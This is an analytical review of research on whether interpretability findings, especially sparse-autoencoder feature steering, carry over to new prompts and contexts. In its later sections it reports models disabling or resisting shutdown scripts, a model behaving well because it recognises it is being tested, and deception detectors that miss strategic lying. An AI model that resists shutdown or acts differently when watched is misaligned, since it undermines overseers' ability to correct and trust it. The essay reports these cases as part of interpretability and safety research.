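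The second half concerns the researchers' success at predicting models' behavior. It would be a remarkable coincidence for a feature-based explanation to keep correctly predicting what a model will do on inputs not used to build the explanation if the model contained nothing like those features.

The first half of the argument is plausible but gives little support to any particular feature. It implies that a model that generalizes has some internal structure, but not that the entries in an SAE's dictionary correspond to that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. And because their definition of faithfulness refers to a distribution of inputs, an explanation can be faithful on one distribution and fail on another.

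The second half depends on a record of correct predictions on new inputs, and a few striking conversations are little evidence of one. Putnam could point to centuries of physics and chemistry for such a record. Interpretability researchers need to test systematically whether a mechanism found on one set of inputs predicts behaviour on another.

### Predicting right and wrong answers on altered prompts

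Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They looked for parts of the model that cause its correct answers on ordinary prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter to the task and checked whether those parts could be used to tell which of the new answers were right.

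They used five tasks and altered each in two ways, choosing changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy:

| Task | What the model has to do | Changes to the prompts, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the right one of two names | Names from another language (98% → 83%); reworded template (98% → 71%) |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Different currency format (96% → 91%); typos (96% → 80%) |
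| RAVEL | Recall facts about entities | Another language (90% → 86%); different worked examples in the prompt (90% → 78%) |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Different option symbols (65% → 60%); distracting text (65% → 55%) |
| UnlearnHP | Follow an instruction to act as if it had forgotten Harry Potter | Longer prompts (97% → 96%); reworded template (97% → 92%) |

**Finding the causal variables.** The method begins with a hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses. For PriceTag, the hypothesis could be that the model computes two yes-or-no variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and answers yes if both are true. To find where the model stores the first variable, one makes the kind of swap between two runs that Millière proposes:

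new activation = (I − P) × activation on prompt 1 + P × activation on prompt 2

P projects onto a subspace, so the formula takes that subspace's contents from the second prompt and everything else from the first. Suppose the bounds are $3 and $8 in both prompts, and the prices are $2 in the first and $9 in the second. The correct answer to each is no, but $2 is below the upper bound and $9 is above the lower one. If P captures exactly the variable "above the lower bound", the swap should make that variable true and leave "below the upper bound" true, so the model should answer yes. A yes would be good evidence for the hypothesis because neither prompt would produce it alone.

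A training procedure called distributed alignment search adjusts P so that the outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's predictions on as many pairs of prompts as possible. Huang and colleagues took their algorithms from earlier work. They were confident in the algorithms for the first two tasks in the table, but knew only part of the mechanism for the other three.

**Counterfactual simulation.** Now take a new prompt, perhaps one with typos, and ask whether the model's answer to it is right. Huang and colleagues copy the contents of the subspace from the new prompt into k ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. They then count how often the outputs change as the algorithm predicts:

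score = (number of swaps that give the predicted answer) / k

If 18 of 20 swaps work, the score is 0.9. The idea is that a model with a systematic solution will keep using it as long as it answers correctly. A low score suggests that the model did not compute the variable properly on the new prompt, so any correct answer would be partly luck. A variant uses output token probabilities instead of counting answers.

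**Value probing** takes less compute because it needs no swaps once the subspace is known. Huang and colleagues train a linear classifier to predict the variable's value, such as "true" or "false", from the subspace, and use the classifier's confidence as the score. An activation halfway between the two values gets a low score.

They compared both methods with simpler ones. Some use the probability the model gives to its own answer. Others use classifiers trained to tell right answers from wrong ones, based on activations that were not chosen for any causal role, such as those at the last token of the prompt.

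The measure of success is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

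Knowing the mechanism helped little on ordinary prompts. For PriceTag, a classifier at the last token reached 0.955 and counterfactual simulation 0.907. But when the currency format changed, the classifier fell to 0.627 and counterfactual simulation only to 0.856. When the names in the sentence-completion task came from another language, counterfactual simulation reached 0.997, while the model's own confidence reached at most 0.767. Over all the altered prompts, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods, and it came first in eight of the ten tests.

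Value probing did much worse and was sometimes less effective than the model's own confidence. MMLU was also difficult for the causal methods. Huang and colleagues think this is because subjects such as law and algebra have little in common beyond the multiple-choice format, so the hypothesized algorithm captures only a small part of what the model does.

In a comparison of many locations in the model, a large number predicted correctness on ordinary prompts, but very few still did on altered ones. Those few largely coincided with the locations that causally affect the answer. This is probably the best support for the working-parts view, because it suggests that what a model uses to get its answers is more stable across contexts than what merely correlates with them.

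Still, some subspaces in early layers passed the swapping test for causal effect almost perfectly but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes those variables easily whether or not it goes on to get the answer right. Its accuracy also fell from 98% to 71% on reworded sentences, which should not have happened if it had solved them with the same mechanism every time. So even one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models does not always carry over, though one can often tell when it has failed.

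This is only indirect evidence about steering, because Huang and colleagues predict whether answers are correct, not whether an intervention will work in a new context. Their swaps are interventions, but they move a value from an unfamiliar prompt into a familiar one. A high score shows that the model represented the variable in its usual form on the unfamiliar prompt. Steering on that prompt would also require later layers to use the variable in the usual way. In the earlier example where the refusal score is 2bc, b could have the same form in conversations and in source code, while c is zero in code. Swapping b from code into a conversation would then work perfectly, even though steering with b in code would do nothing.

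Huang and colleagues' subspaces also come from a supervised search that starts with a known algorithm and keeps the directions that make the swaps succeed. An SAE selects its directions for accurate and sparse reconstruction, regardless of their effects. The stability they found may therefore be specific to directions chosen for their causal role, and many SAE features may lack it.

One could find out by applying the same test to SAE features. Huang and colleagues suggest something similar for automatically generated descriptions of subspaces. They propose treating a description as the hypothesis that the input determines the concept and the concept determines the output, and checking this with swaps before relying on it. For an SAE feature, one would have to swap values in both directions, from familiar prompts into unfamiliar ones and from unfamiliar prompts into familiar ones.

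## The view that the demonstrations are selected cases

Sceptics accept that the Golden Gate Bridge feature steers Claude much as its label suggests, but doubt that it is typical. An SAE has thousands or millions of features, so a research team could find a few striking successes even if most features had weak or unpredictable effects. Outsiders cannot check this because they have no access to Claude's activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) therefore repeats the main experiments on a public model.

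### A replication on Llama

They used Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta with eight billion parameters, and a public set of SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers. Each SAE has 32,768 features, about a million in all. OpenAI's o4-mini labeled each feature by reading texts on which the feature was active. According to the paper's appendix, the strength multiplies the feature's direction, so a strength of 10 does not mean ten times the feature's maximum, unlike in the experiments on Claude.

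The basic results held up. A layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on a passage about a café in English, German and Japanese. Its activity rose across four groups of test sentences, from those about physics and beetles to those about coffee itself. Steering worked in both directions. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but at strength 2 it wrote about coffee. When the prompt described a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast, the model normally named Arabica coffee, but at strength −2 it wrote "100% natural" and moved on to protein. Steering also worked with more abstract features, including one for lists that turned a description of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments.

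Other features behaved less well. Over 150 features in these SAEs have labels that mention coffee, and three share the label "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered with each of the three on "My favorite drink is":

| Strength | Layer 6 feature | Layer 19 feature | Layer 29 feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee drinks | Margarita | Margarita |
| 5 | Broken text full of "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita |
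| 10 | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text |

No single strength makes all three produce fluent text about coffee. Scale may explain part of the difference, since activations tend to be larger in later layers, so the same addition has less effect there. Tuning the strength for each feature would fix that, but small changes in strength can change the output a lot. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, strength 5 produced text about coffee, 6 produced text about hot tea, and 8 produced broken sentences.

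Some of the odd results may be noise, because the model's output is partly random and the paper gives one continuation per setting. The paper contains two unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is" that diverge after the first sentence. Noise may explain why a tennis feature changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis only at strength 2. The result for the "pigeons and airborne topics" feature is harder to dismiss. At strengths 2, 5 and 10, it changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin.

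The labels were also a poor guide to how similar features differ. Layer 18 alone has five coffee features. For each one, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that closely fit its label, such as "latte art" for the feature about café culture, and measured the activity of all five features on all 50 terms. If the labels were accurate, each set of terms should activate its own feature more than the other four. That happened for two of the five sets, and chance would give one on average. Steering did separate the features somewhat. At strength 10, three produced text about coffee, one produced text about wine, and one produced text that drifted into tea.

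The feature that produced wine is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", but it was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself. It was active after "cup of" or "drank", even when the next word was "poison". Another feature, with a label about climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so the label describes very little of what activates it.

### Coffee, coffins and the choice of description

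The layer 29 feature in the table is active on "coffin" as well as on "coffeeshop". Ronge and colleagues prompted the model with the start of a sentence about a funeral, ending with five people who "lowered the". The unsteered model continued with "coffin into the grave". When they suppressed the feature at strength −20, the model wrote "casket into the ground".

Did the intervention generalize from coffee to funerals? Suppose the output measure is the probability that the next word has to do with coffee. At a funeral this is close to zero with or without the edit, so the measure shows no effect, and the label "references to coffee" gives no reason to expect "coffin" to disappear. Now let the measure be the probability that the next word begins with "coff". On the same prompt, the same edit has a large negative effect, just as the label "words beginning with 'coff'" predicts. The two labels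 compare as follows:

| Test | Prediction of "references to coffee" | Prediction of "words beginning with 'coff'" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature on "My favorite drink is" | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee |
| Suppress it in the funeral sentence | "Coffin" stays | "Coffin" disappears | "Casket" |

Whether an intervention generalizes therefore depends on which description of the feature one tests. A researcher who tried only the drink prompt would have accepted the wrong label, because coffee is the only common drink that begins with "coff".

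Some descriptions are still better than others. Anyone can invent a label that fits known results, as Goodman's riddle shows, and "words beginning with 'coff'" came after the discovery about coffins, so it needs new tests. If suppressing the feature also made the model write that a war had emptied the royal "treasury" instead of the "coffers", the label would have correctly predicted a result nobody had looked at. The funeral result rests on one continuation of one prompt. "Casket" is so close in meaning to "coffin" that a random perturbation of the same size might also have produced it, and Ronge and colleagues report no such control.

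Even the better label does not fit a passage about a barista, where the feature was not active on the word "coffee". Ronge and colleagues note that "coffee" is a single token in Llama's vocabulary, so it does not contain the token "coff". The most accurate label for the feature's activity may therefore be "the token 'coff'", although strengthening the feature readily produces text about coffee.

Strengthening a layer 18 feature labeled as being about Morocco gives a similar result. On a prompt about a country in North Africa, it changed the model's answer from Algeria to Morocco. On "My day starts", it made the model repeat the word "morning" without mentioning Morocco. The feature is also active on "morsel" and "morals", so a label about words containing "mor" fits its effects across prompts much better than the Morocco label does.

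Such mismatches also occur outside spelling. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied features that were most active where an assistant says it is an AI. Steering with them brought out a second style, a contemplative voice in a small Qwen model and a collective "we" in a small Gemma model. They conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, not what it causes. They also found three features that could be suppressed one at a time without disrupting the model, but suppressing all three together made it answer unrelated tasks with placeholder text. Testing one feature at one strength would not have revealed either result.

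### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith gave a more general reason for caution in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), written in a personal capacity while he was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team. He distinguishes the weak linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from the strong one, that they represent all or nearly all of them this way. Smith thinks there is good evidence for the weak version, but warns against treating the examples that fit it as typical of how networks handle information.

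The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong version with the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If it were true, a large enough list of features would describe a model completely. One could then check a model's safety by going through the list, as some researchers have proposed.

Smith objects that a feature's meaning is how the network uses it, which may vary by context. While studying how small models process relative clauses, Smith found features that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that activated these features most strongly suggested a narrower role, so a label based on those texts would have led a researcher to expect too narrow an effect.

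A network also doesn't need a direction for everything it can do. Smith borrows Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess program might move its knights correctly because of many small heuristics, with nothing inside it that stands for the rule. If a model's tendency to deceive were tacit in this sense, a researcher could ablate every feature with "deception" in its label and leave much of the tendency in place.

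A larger dictionary will not necessarily help. Smith imagines a model that represents three colours and three shapes with six directions. An SAE with more entries than it needs might learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape. If the only red things in the example texts were circles, a researcher might label the red-circle feature "red". Ablating it would have no effect on a red square, because the feature is inactive there. Adding entries can therefore shrink the range of contexts in which each one has an effect.

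In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. Smith still considers SAEs useful for exploration. Under this argument, a few good features do not show that all features are good, which most weakens the plan of checking a complete list. The argument gives much less reason to doubt any particular feature, since the weak version allows for many directions whose effects carry over.

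### Internal methods without behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, the philosophers Friedman and Duede (2026) criticize attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. They consider the usual methods "too fragile" unless researchers combine them with tests of behaviour in many contexts. For example, researchers hoping to find something like belief have trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. One early classifier, trained on affirmative sentences, failed on negated ones.

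A classifier that passed such tests might still be detecting something other than belief. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. A lawyer can accept in court that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states guide action and are fairly coherent, so the criteria researchers use for belief would often fit acceptance too. But acceptance varies with the practical stakes and belief is not supposed to, so telling them apart requires changing the stakes to see whether the state changes.

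Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience. When two weakly electric fish meet, each changes its electric field to avoid jamming the other's. Researchers mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They later observed how the fish catch prey, and only then realized that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments.

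Friedman and Duede recommend severe testing as a remedy, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. By this standard, "My favorite drink is" is a poor test of the label "references to coffee", because the rival label passes too. The funeral sentence is a much more severe test. Friedman and Duede's argument is about mental states, so applying the idea to SAE features extends it.

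Friedman and Duede's charge of fragility is too sweeping if applied to all internal methods. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, variables inside the model were often better than its output probabilities at predicting whether it would answer altered prompts correctly. Behavioural tests also face the problem of unseen cases, and Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context need not hold in another. Neither point undermines their demand for severe tests.

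### How well the replies work

One reply to Ronge and colleagues is that their model and SAEs are small. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE has roughly a thousand times as many features as each of the Llama SAEs, and a dictionary of that size might well have separate entries for coffee and for "coff". But larger dictionaries also split features into near-duplicates. The single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE corresponds to eleven in its largest. It was already hard to choose among five coffee features by their labels, and it could become harder. Unsuitable layers do not explain all the failures either. The coffin feature is near the output, but the Morocco, pigeon and tennis features are all in the middle of the network, where steering worked best. Larger SAEs might do better, but this reply gives no strong reason to expect it.

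A more effective reply is that a feature can be real even if its label is wrong. The coffin and Morocco features had fairly consistent effects once Ronge and colleagues saw what they responded to. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that SAE features steer much better when researchers choose the labels by a different method. This reply defends the features as real patterns, but it does not help someone who picks a feature by its label and deploys it, because that person will get the feature's actual effect rather than the one its label describes. Ronge and colleagues also object that the aim was to find human concepts, and "coff" is a string of letters. Nobody has suggested a better label for the pigeon feature that would explain why it produces robins.

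The strongest reply to the replication is that it gives examples of failures rather than a failure rate, as Ronge and colleagues acknowledge. If 1% of the million features in their SAEs misbehaved, there would be about 10,000 failures to find, so a handful of failures is compatible with 99% reliability. A handful of successes on Claude is likewise compatible with 1% reliability. Ronge and colleagues answer that even a few easily found failures are worrying if the method is meant for safety-critical use. This is a reasonable argument for testing labels before trusting them, but it doesn't show that most features fail.

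More systematic evidence comes from Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and three types of SAE with about 65,000 features each. For each feature they studied, they took many contexts where it was active and ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations, with and without the feature. They then recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. If a feature always had the same effect on the output, these changes would all point in one direction, but they rarely did. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects with some structure, but these usually spanned several directions. The effects of features tied to operations such as copying were mostly scattered.

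This is strong evidence against the idea that a typical feature pushes the output the same way everywhere. It doesn't measure how often labels fail, because a feature that helps the model copy words should have different effects in different contexts. In one of Hoang and colleagues' tasks, the model has to repeat whichever random word followed a pattern earlier in the prompt. Removing a copying feature might make "enlarged" less likely on one prompt and "berry" less likely on the next, and the label "helps to copy the earlier word" predicts both changes. To estimate how often labels fail, researchers would have to pick features at random and write down what each label predicts before they intervene.

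## Two further views: state the causal assumptions, or test on the task at hand

Optimists and sceptics disagree about how often an intervention's effect carries over to new contexts. Other researchers ask what would justify expecting it to. Some of them draw on causal inference and want researchers to state the assumptions behind every claim that an effect will carry over. Others, most prominently a team at Google DeepMind, prefer to test the intervention on a task that matters and keep whichever method performs best.

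### Pearl's ladder

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalize because the evidence answers a different question from the one in the claim. They sort questions using the causal ladder of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. Its three rungs are association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case if something had been different). Evidence from a lower rung does not settle a question on a higher one. Their running example is refusal, including refusal of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around it:

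| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | One can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the model's own mechanism for refusing, and whether the change works on new jailbreaks |
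| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked on that prompt | Whether it would work on any other prompt |

Steering experiments belong on the middle rung of the causal ladder, which covers interventions. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single prompt, so reaching it would not make the results more general. Generalization is a separate problem that needs its own assumptions.

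Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research rarely reaches the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, which concerns counterfactuals. One counterfactual question is what a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have written if layer 5 had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering it is to infer from the actual run the unrecorded factors that shaped it, change the activation, and compute the output with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues think the usual experiment only changes the activation and lacks the causal model that the other steps require.

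This seems too strict for questions about activations. The network's weights and code are a complete causal model of it, and a researcher can hold the random choice of tokens fixed by reusing the seed. The objection is stronger for questions about concepts. To find out what a model would have written if it had not represented a request as harmful, a researcher has to know which activations represent harmfulness, and rerunning the prompt does not show which ones do.

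Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers to see how often papers claim more than their evidence supports. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording was on a higher rung than the method. In a typical case, researchers change a model's behaviour by altering some components, then report that they have found "the circuit" responsible. Excusing conventional phrases like this lowers the figure to 47%. Both figures are rough, because the coding ignored hedges such as "may" and the seven language models that classified the claims agreed only moderately. The figures also don't estimate how many effects would fail on new prompts, since they concern only how the claims were worded.

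### What the evidence can identify

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to begin by naming the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate. It might be the average change in refusal rate, over a given set of prompts, from adding a certain vector at layer 12 with strength 4. The intervention class is the set of manipulations needed to measure the estimand, here additions of that vector. The equivalence class is the set of all hypotheses about the model that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. The estimand is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis in the equivalence class.

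Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, put the condition in symbols. Let P(M) be the data that a causal model M would produce, and let Q(M) be its answer to the question. Then Q is identifiable under a set of assumptions if, for any two models that satisfy them,

P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

In the earlier example of directions a and b, the refusal scores m = 2a and m = 2b fit the text equally well, so the effect of steering with a can't be identified from text alone, but one steering experiment settles it. If every experiment uses conversations, however, m = 2b and m = 2bc remain in the same equivalence class, and the effect of steering with b in source code is unidentified until someone tests it there. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

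Ties like this occur in real networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports small-scale experiments in which several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and several different algorithms matched its internal computation perfectly. SAEs have a similar problem. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, although the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to be stable. A researcher who steers with an unstable feature is using one of many decompositions that fit about equally well. The steering may still work, but the SAE's good fit is no reason to expect it to work in other contexts.

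Identifiability is useful in practice because it can indicate where an intervention will fail. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE, developed by some of the same researchers, that learns from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Under certain conditions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, it will not recover them separately. A user who knows this can predict problems on texts where the sentiment must change but the topic must not, and can fix them by collecting pairs in which only one of the two changes. The proof covers only what the SAE recovers, so intervention experiments are still needed to test whether the model uses those directions.

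### Carrying an effect to a new mix of prompts

Pearl and Bareinboim write mainly about transportability, which they define as a "license to transfer causal effects" from an experiment to a population where researchers can only observe. They complain that scientists "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". By this they mean that scientists readily list reasons why a result might not hold elsewhere but seldom state the conditions under which it would.

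Their first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment at each age. New York's population is older, so the average effect there will probably differ. But if people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, one can weight the effects measured in Los Angeles by the ages of New Yorkers to get New York's average effect without a second trial.

The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose a steering vector raises the refusal rate by 0.60 on short prompts and by 0.10 on long ones, and the new context has more long prompts:

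| Prompts | Effect on refusal rate | Share in discovery context | Share in new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | +0.60 | 80% | 30% |
| Long | +0.10 | 20% | 70% |
| All | | average effect +0.50 | predicted effect +0.25 |

The prediction comes from

E(I, new) = 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.25

A researcher can get it by counting prompt lengths in the new context, without steering the model there. Using the original +0.50 would overstate the effect by a factor of two.

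The prediction is correct only if the contexts differ in no relevant way except length. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such a prediction can fail by replacing age with language skill, which varies with age but doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so they may respond differently.

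Length could be a stand-in of this kind. Suppose the vector raises refusal by 0.60 on prose and has no effect on prompts that contain code. In the discovery context, all the short prompts were prose and five out of six long prompts contained code, which produces the +0.10 for long prompts in the table. If the new context is a coding assistant in which every prompt contains code, the true effect is zero. If the long prompts are instead pasted news articles and the short ones are ordinary questions, the true effect is +0.60. Both contexts can have the same 30% of short prompts, so we can't tell that the predicted +0.25 is wrong by counting lengths, only by knowing why the prompts are long.

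Another mistake is to group cases by something that the intervention changes. Refusals are usually short, so steering towards refusal shortens the model's replies. If a researcher groups prompts by reply length, the weighted average across groups no longer gives the overall effect, even in the original context. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version, in which a drug changes a blood marker that then influences the disease.

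Their general method is to draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Mathematical rules then determine whether the effect carries over and, if so, the formula for calculating it. If every variable is marked, there is no reason to think the populations share any mechanism, so an experiment in one is no guide to the other.

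Contexts are simpler to compare for a steered model than for a city, because the model's weights are the same in every context. The same prompt with the same intervention gives the same distribution of outputs, so contexts differ only in their prompts. Grouping prompts by their exact text would therefore always be valid, but it would be useless because a new prompt has no measured effect. The hard part is finding a coarser property, such as length or the presence of code, that captures everything relevant to the effect.

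Nobody has shown that this can be done reliably for features. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have largely not adopted the tools of transportability. They pose as an open question whether those tools can predict which prompts an edit will affect before anyone edits the model.

### The pragmatic view

In medicine, a formula that replaces a second trial can save years, but a second steering experiment may take minutes. If a researcher has sample prompts from the new context, steering the model on them is usually easier than defending assumptions about how the new prompts differ from the old ones.

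This is close to the attitude of Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members include Lewis Smith. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now considers this neither close nor necessary. It wants each project to start from a "North Star", a goal that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well. Because researchers can rarely study that goal directly, the team recommends choosing a "proxy task", defined as "an objective task that gives empirical feedback". It also recommends "method minimalism", which means trying prompting, steering and other simple methods before anything elaborate. On this view, a steering vector is worth using if it beats the alternatives on the task, even if no one has shown that it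 is the model's own concept of anything.

This change came partly from the team's experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active features. In hindsight, the team found it hard to say what an improvement on that measure meant. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built on a few interpretable SAE features would hold up better on new distributions than ordinary classifiers. Mostly, they did not. The team still values SAEs for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but recommends a purpose-built dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for. A pragmatist would naturally look for evidence in comparisons with simple baselines, such as those in the AxBench benchmark.

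Barez and colleagues contrast this programme with "ambitious" interpretability, whose supporters think only full understanding can rule out hidden failures. Full understanding would be the better guarantee, but current tools are far from providing it.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector.

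The example is impressive, but it still relies partly on a claim about what the vector represents. In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues note that the vector may also contain concepts related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt that this happened, but the 8% alone is consistent with both explanations, and an auditor needs to know which is right. An auditor could test this by subtracting the vector on prompts that the model already treats as real use. If the vector only encodes awareness of tests, the model's behaviour should change little, but if subtracting it causes misconduct directly, misconduct should increase there too.

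A pragmatist can run that experiment. Nanda and colleagues allow a proxy task to be as simple as "I predict intervention X will have effect Y", but they ask for nontrivial predictions when a project aims at understanding. Like Joshi and colleagues, they want predictions that could fail. The remaining disagreement is over whether researchers should state the rival explanations and the conditions for transfer before trusting a success.

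### Contexts that nobody can test in advance

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this risk and describe a lie detector that does well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", but misses strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep asking, "What happens when I test on a different distribution?"

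Testing on the task at hand works for distributions one can obtain. For a future model, or a jailbreak that nobody has invented, the pragmatist has to assume that it will resemble what has already been tested. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to look "similar-ish to current LLMs" (large language models), and admit that it is hard to tell which findings will transfer. Their expectation is an assumption about transportability, but a vague one, because it does not specify which similarities matter.

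One of Nanda and colleagues' own cases shows why that matters. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. When the team made clear in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. Nanda's team could only speculate about why, because those models are closed. The intervention here was a prompt, so the problem is not limited to features. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues more generally, using deception detectors as its example, that people can build and use pragmatic tools without understanding the model, but need that understanding to check whether the tools can be trusted.

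A hypothesis about the mechanism at least gives a definite prediction for an untested case. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an agent that solves a puzzle about pairs of faces. If the agent uses a general algorithm to compare expressions, the same algorithm should also work on a version with shapes and arrows, which a high score on the faces alone would not let us predict.

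The causal theorist is in difficulty too when nobody can check the assumptions. But it is still possible to calculate how much depends on them. Suppose that reweighting gives +0.25 for the familiar prompts in a new context, and that 10% of the prompts there are unlike anything tested. A refusal rate lies between 0 and 1, so the effect on the unfamiliar prompts must lie between −1 and +1. The overall effect is then between

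0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 = +0.125 and 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = +0.325

If unfamiliar prompts make up less than 20% of the total, the vector is sure to raise refusal on average, whatever it does to those prompts. Above 20%, it might lower average refusal instead. An attacker who can choose every prompt can make them all unfamiliar, so the calculation gives no guarantee in that case.

The causal view also has no successful forecasts about features so far. Joshi and colleagues say that thinking about identifiability makes the poor performance of SAE classifiers on new distributions "predictable rather than surprising", but they wrote this after the classifiers had failed. They leave it to future work to check whether their framework can predict failures in advance. The pragmatists at least made their prediction about those classifiers beforehand, and changed their approach when it proved wrong.

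In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose a view between the two positions. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to show neural activity because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability methods, including SAEs and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

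For steering, researchers can use the alternatives to choose which prompts to test. In the example with short and long prompts, a researcher who suspected that code might matter could measure the effect separately on short prose, long prose, short code and long code. This would show that length is irrelevant, and the corrected calculation would predict no effect in the coding assistant. The pragmatist's usual check, a fresh sample from the original mix of prompts, would have reproduced the +0.50 without revealing the problem. But the four-way test works only because someone thought of code, and a causal diagram can't account for a relevant difference that nobody has put in it.

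## Do effects hold on new prompts of the same kind?

The smallest change from the discovery context is to use new questions from the same dataset. A slightly larger change is to keep the questions but use a different system prompt. Tan and colleagues tested both in 2024 and found that a steering vector's average effect carries over fairly well, but its effect on single questions varies widely. In some datasets, the vector shifts the model's answers in the wrong direction on nearly half the questions. Some later work cites these mixed results as evidence that steering vectors fail to generalize, which overstates them.

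### How steerable a behaviour is

Tan and colleagues used 40 datasets. Most contain 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote to measure a trait, such as narcissism, political liberalism or a desire to avoid being shut down. In each dataset, they computed the vector from 40% of the questions, chose settings on another 10%, and tested it on the remaining 50%. They used two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

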